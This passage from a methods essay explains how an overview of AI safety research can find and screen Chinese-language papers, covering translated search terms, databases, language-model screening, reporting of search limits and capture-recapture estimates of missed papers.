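| Jailbreaks | jailbreak | 越狱 | Unlocked phones, prison escapes |
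| Red-teaming | red teaming | 红队测试 | Tests of computer networks |
| Interpretability | interpretability | 可解释性 | Medical and credit models |
| Loss of control | loss of control | 失控 | Vehicles |

Combining each Chinese term with a word for AI, such as 人工智能 or 大模型 (large model), removes many false matches. The team can then test the terms by checking whether the search finds 20 relevant papers it already knows. If the search finds only 12, the team can look for terms to add in the titles and abstracts of the other eight. This work should take no more than a day or two.

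Databases can also limit the search. Vu and colleagues found that one Vietnamese database accepted 12 keywords and another only eight, and neither could search full texts. The researchers had to use more general terms and sort the results by hand.

### Where to look

A reasonable minimum is to search one Chinese index and one dedicated tracker. In the study of drug trials, the index Wanfang held 101 of the 102 Chinese articles, while CNKI held only 66. The articles missing from CNKI were mainly in journals of the Chinese Medical Association, so the gap may be much smaller for computing. Concordia's database of frontier safety papers is the obvious tracker, and it comes with a guide to its methods. It can't replace the index, though, because it leaves out research on smaller models.

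Searching, downloading the records and removing duplicates might take two days. The main risk is relying too much on one source. Ewald et al. (2022) found that searching at least two databases reduced the risk of missing eligible studies.

A team that doesn't trust its search terms can instead read every title in a few well-chosen journals, as Amano and colleagues did for conservation. This is slow, and fewer than 0.3% of the papers they screened were eligible, although the highest share in a Japanese journal was 26.7%. For AI safety, a sensible trial would cover one year of two computing journals and a policy journal.

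### Screening the results

Software can translate the 1,000 abstracts for almost nothing, and reading them at one a minute takes about 17 hours. If 100 papers look relevant, spending 15 minutes on the full text of each adds 25 hours. The bilingual researcher should check the key terms in every borderline case, especially whether *anquan* means safety or security.

Machine translation used to be a serious weakness. Cohen and colleagues cite a 2013 test in which people used Google Translate to extract data from papers in five languages, and the results were least accurate for Chinese. Translation has improved a great deal since then, but even a good translation can't show what an author meant by an ambiguous word.

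Searchers also need practice applying the rules. Amano and colleagues gave theirs 19 worked examples, then had them screen 51 English papers and explain each decision. Searchers kept any paper they weren't sure about, and an experienced assessor later checked its English title, its abstract and a one-sentence summary. The assessors mostly didn't read the original language, so a small team could do the same with one bilingual member.

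A language model can do much of the first screening, but its mistakes are hard to see because nobody reads the papers it rejects. Arb's filter missed papers even though, according to the *Methodology*, the team gave its models one simple task at a time and watched the results closely. The team later checked the links by hand, but a model had already filtered them, so a rejected paper could return only if someone added it separately.

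A bilingual researcher can estimate how many eligible papers the filter missed by reading a random sample of the rejects. Suppose a model keeps 200 of 1,000 Chinese candidates, and 120 of the 200 prove eligible. The researcher then reads 100 of the 800 rejects and finds five eligible papers. That suggests about 40 eligible papers among all the rejects, so the filter found about 120 of 160, or 75%. Finding none in the sample would be encouraging, but about 3% of the rejects, or 24 papers, could still be eligible.

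The team should check what share of eligible papers its filter keeps in English as well as in Chinese. A filter that keeps 95% of eligible English papers and 75% of Chinese ones would make China's share look too small, even if the search found every eligible paper.

### Reporting what wasn't searched

Writing up the search takes another half day, bringing the total to roughly 80 hours. Arb's review covers about 70 research agendas, which would take 140 hours at two hours each. Adding Chinese properly would therefore take a small team a lot of time, and cost and time were also the most obvious obstacles for the Campbell reviewers.

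A review can report its language limits briefly. The study plan *What evidence exists regarding the effects of photovoltaic panels on biodiversity?* states that the team will search in English and keep papers in English or French because its members read those languages. *Evidence on the performance of nature-based solutions interventions for coastal protection* reports that the team found 36 articles in other languages that it couldn't screen. That number is more useful than a general warning, though it counts only the foreign-language papers that an English search happened to find.

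An AI safety overview could say: "We searched arXiv in English and Wanfang in Chinese for papers from 2026. We did not search in Japanese, Korean or Russian, or look for company reports on WeChat." The search terms, the dates and the number of papers left after each stage can go in an appendix.

### Estimating how much is still missing

A team can estimate how many papers it missed by comparing two lists. Ecologists developed this method, called capture–recapture, to count animals. They catch and mark some fish, release them, and later count how many fish in a second catch are marked. *Use of the capture-recapture technique* applied the same method to papers by comparing a search of the Medline database with a hand search of one journal.

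Suppose a Western overview lists 40 Chinese-affiliated papers, a dedicated tracker lists 400, and 30 papers are on both lists. The overview includes 30 of the tracker's 400 papers, or 7.5%. If the tracker's papers are typical, the overview also includes 7.5% of all eligible papers, so the total is:

40 ÷ 0.075 = 40 × 400 ÷ 30 ≈ 533

The two lists have 410 different papers between them (40 + 400 − 30), so about 123 of the estimated 533 papers are on neither list. The overview covers 7.5% of the estimated total and the tracker covers 75%.

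With so few shared papers, the estimate is sensitive to chance. *Coverage of the national surveillance system for human Salmonella infections, Belgium, 2016-2020* uses a common correction, which adds one to each count and subtracts one from the result. Here, that gives 41 × 401 ÷ 31 − 1, or about 529 papers, with a 95% range of roughly 440 to 620. The overview's coverage would then be between 6.5% and 9%.

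The calculation assumes that the lists are independent, meaning that a paper on one list is no more likely than any other eligible paper to be on the other. Lists of research often aren't independent, because their compilers notice the same famous papers.

Imagine that there are really 1,000 eligible papers, 100 famous and 900 obscure:

| Papers | Total | In the overview | In the tracker | In both |
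|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famous | 100 | 25 | 100 | 25 |
| Obscure | 900 | 15 | 300 | 5 |
| All | 1,000 | 40 | 400 | 30 |

The bottom row has the same 40, 400 and 30 as before, so the formula still gives 533, but the real total is almost twice that. The famous papers inflate the overlap, which makes both lists look more complete than they are. The overview's true coverage is 4%. Applying the formula to each group separately gives the correct total here, since 25 × 100 ÷ 25 = 100 and 15 × 300 ÷ 5 = 900. In practice, a team could group papers by citations or by whether they are on arXiv.

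The formula overestimates the total when the two lists tend to contain different papers. Applying it to the two reviews of the arthritis test gives 151 × 118 ÷ 4, or about 4,450 studies, which is almost certainly far too many. The reviews overlapped so little because they searched different places and had different rules about patients. For the same reason, a list from arXiv and a list from Wanfang would be a poor pair for this calculation.

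A third list helps reveal such problems. In *Bayesian estimation of a cancer population by capture-recapture with individual capture heterogeneity*, three pairs of medical record sources gave estimates of 958, 814 and 766 breast cancer cases. The researchers used the third source to show that the pair behind the highest estimate wasn't independent, then combined those two sources and got an estimate of about 803 cases. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* strongly recommends using at least three sources.

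Capture-mark-recapture estimates of how many articles a search missed depend on the statistical model. *Regularization approaches in clinical biostatistics* describes a medical review for which one model estimated 82 missing articles and another 127. The method seems most useful for narrow topics with thorough searches. In *Capture-mark-recapture to estimate the number of missed articles for systematic reviews*, a team that had found 40 articles on trauma care estimated that it had missed three, with a range of zero to six.

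The lists must also cover the same topics and dates. Concordia's database from its 2024 report runs from April 2023 to May 2024, so it would have to be compared with Arb's earlier reviews, which had only 200 to 300 links each. Both sources favour papers on large language models, and probably well-known ones, so the estimated total would most likely be too low. Even if the lists aren't independent, those in the example show that at least 410 papers exist, so the overview covers at most 40 of 410, or 9.8%.

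### A narrow overview or a wide one?

A team with little money can reasonably search only in English if it says so. The medical evidence shows that this often has little effect on averages, and stating the limit lets readers judge what the overview can tell them. A careless search in other languages can be worse. Suppose a team searches CNKI for one phrase and adds 20 of the 500 eligible papers in Chinese, and most of those 20 are about content rules. Readers may conclude that Chinese researchers mainly study censorship, even though the 20 papers show only what that phrase finds.

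An overview that covers only English-language research should say so in its title and beside every comparison of countries. A reader who sees a chart of "global AI safety research" may forget this limit or never reach the paragraph that states it.

An overview that declares an English-only scope should still look for English papers from China, because they fall within that scope. Finding them takes wider search terms and a check of author affiliations, but no translation.

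For papers in Chinese, a separate supplement by a bilingual partner is probably better than a few additions to the main list. Cohen and colleagues found that fewer than 3% of the Cochrane Collaboration's medical reviews had searched a Chinese database, and 74% of those that did had an author with a Chinese affiliation. The partner should be a co-author and help set the scope, because someone who joins only to translate will have little chance to point out when the team is looking for the wrong things.
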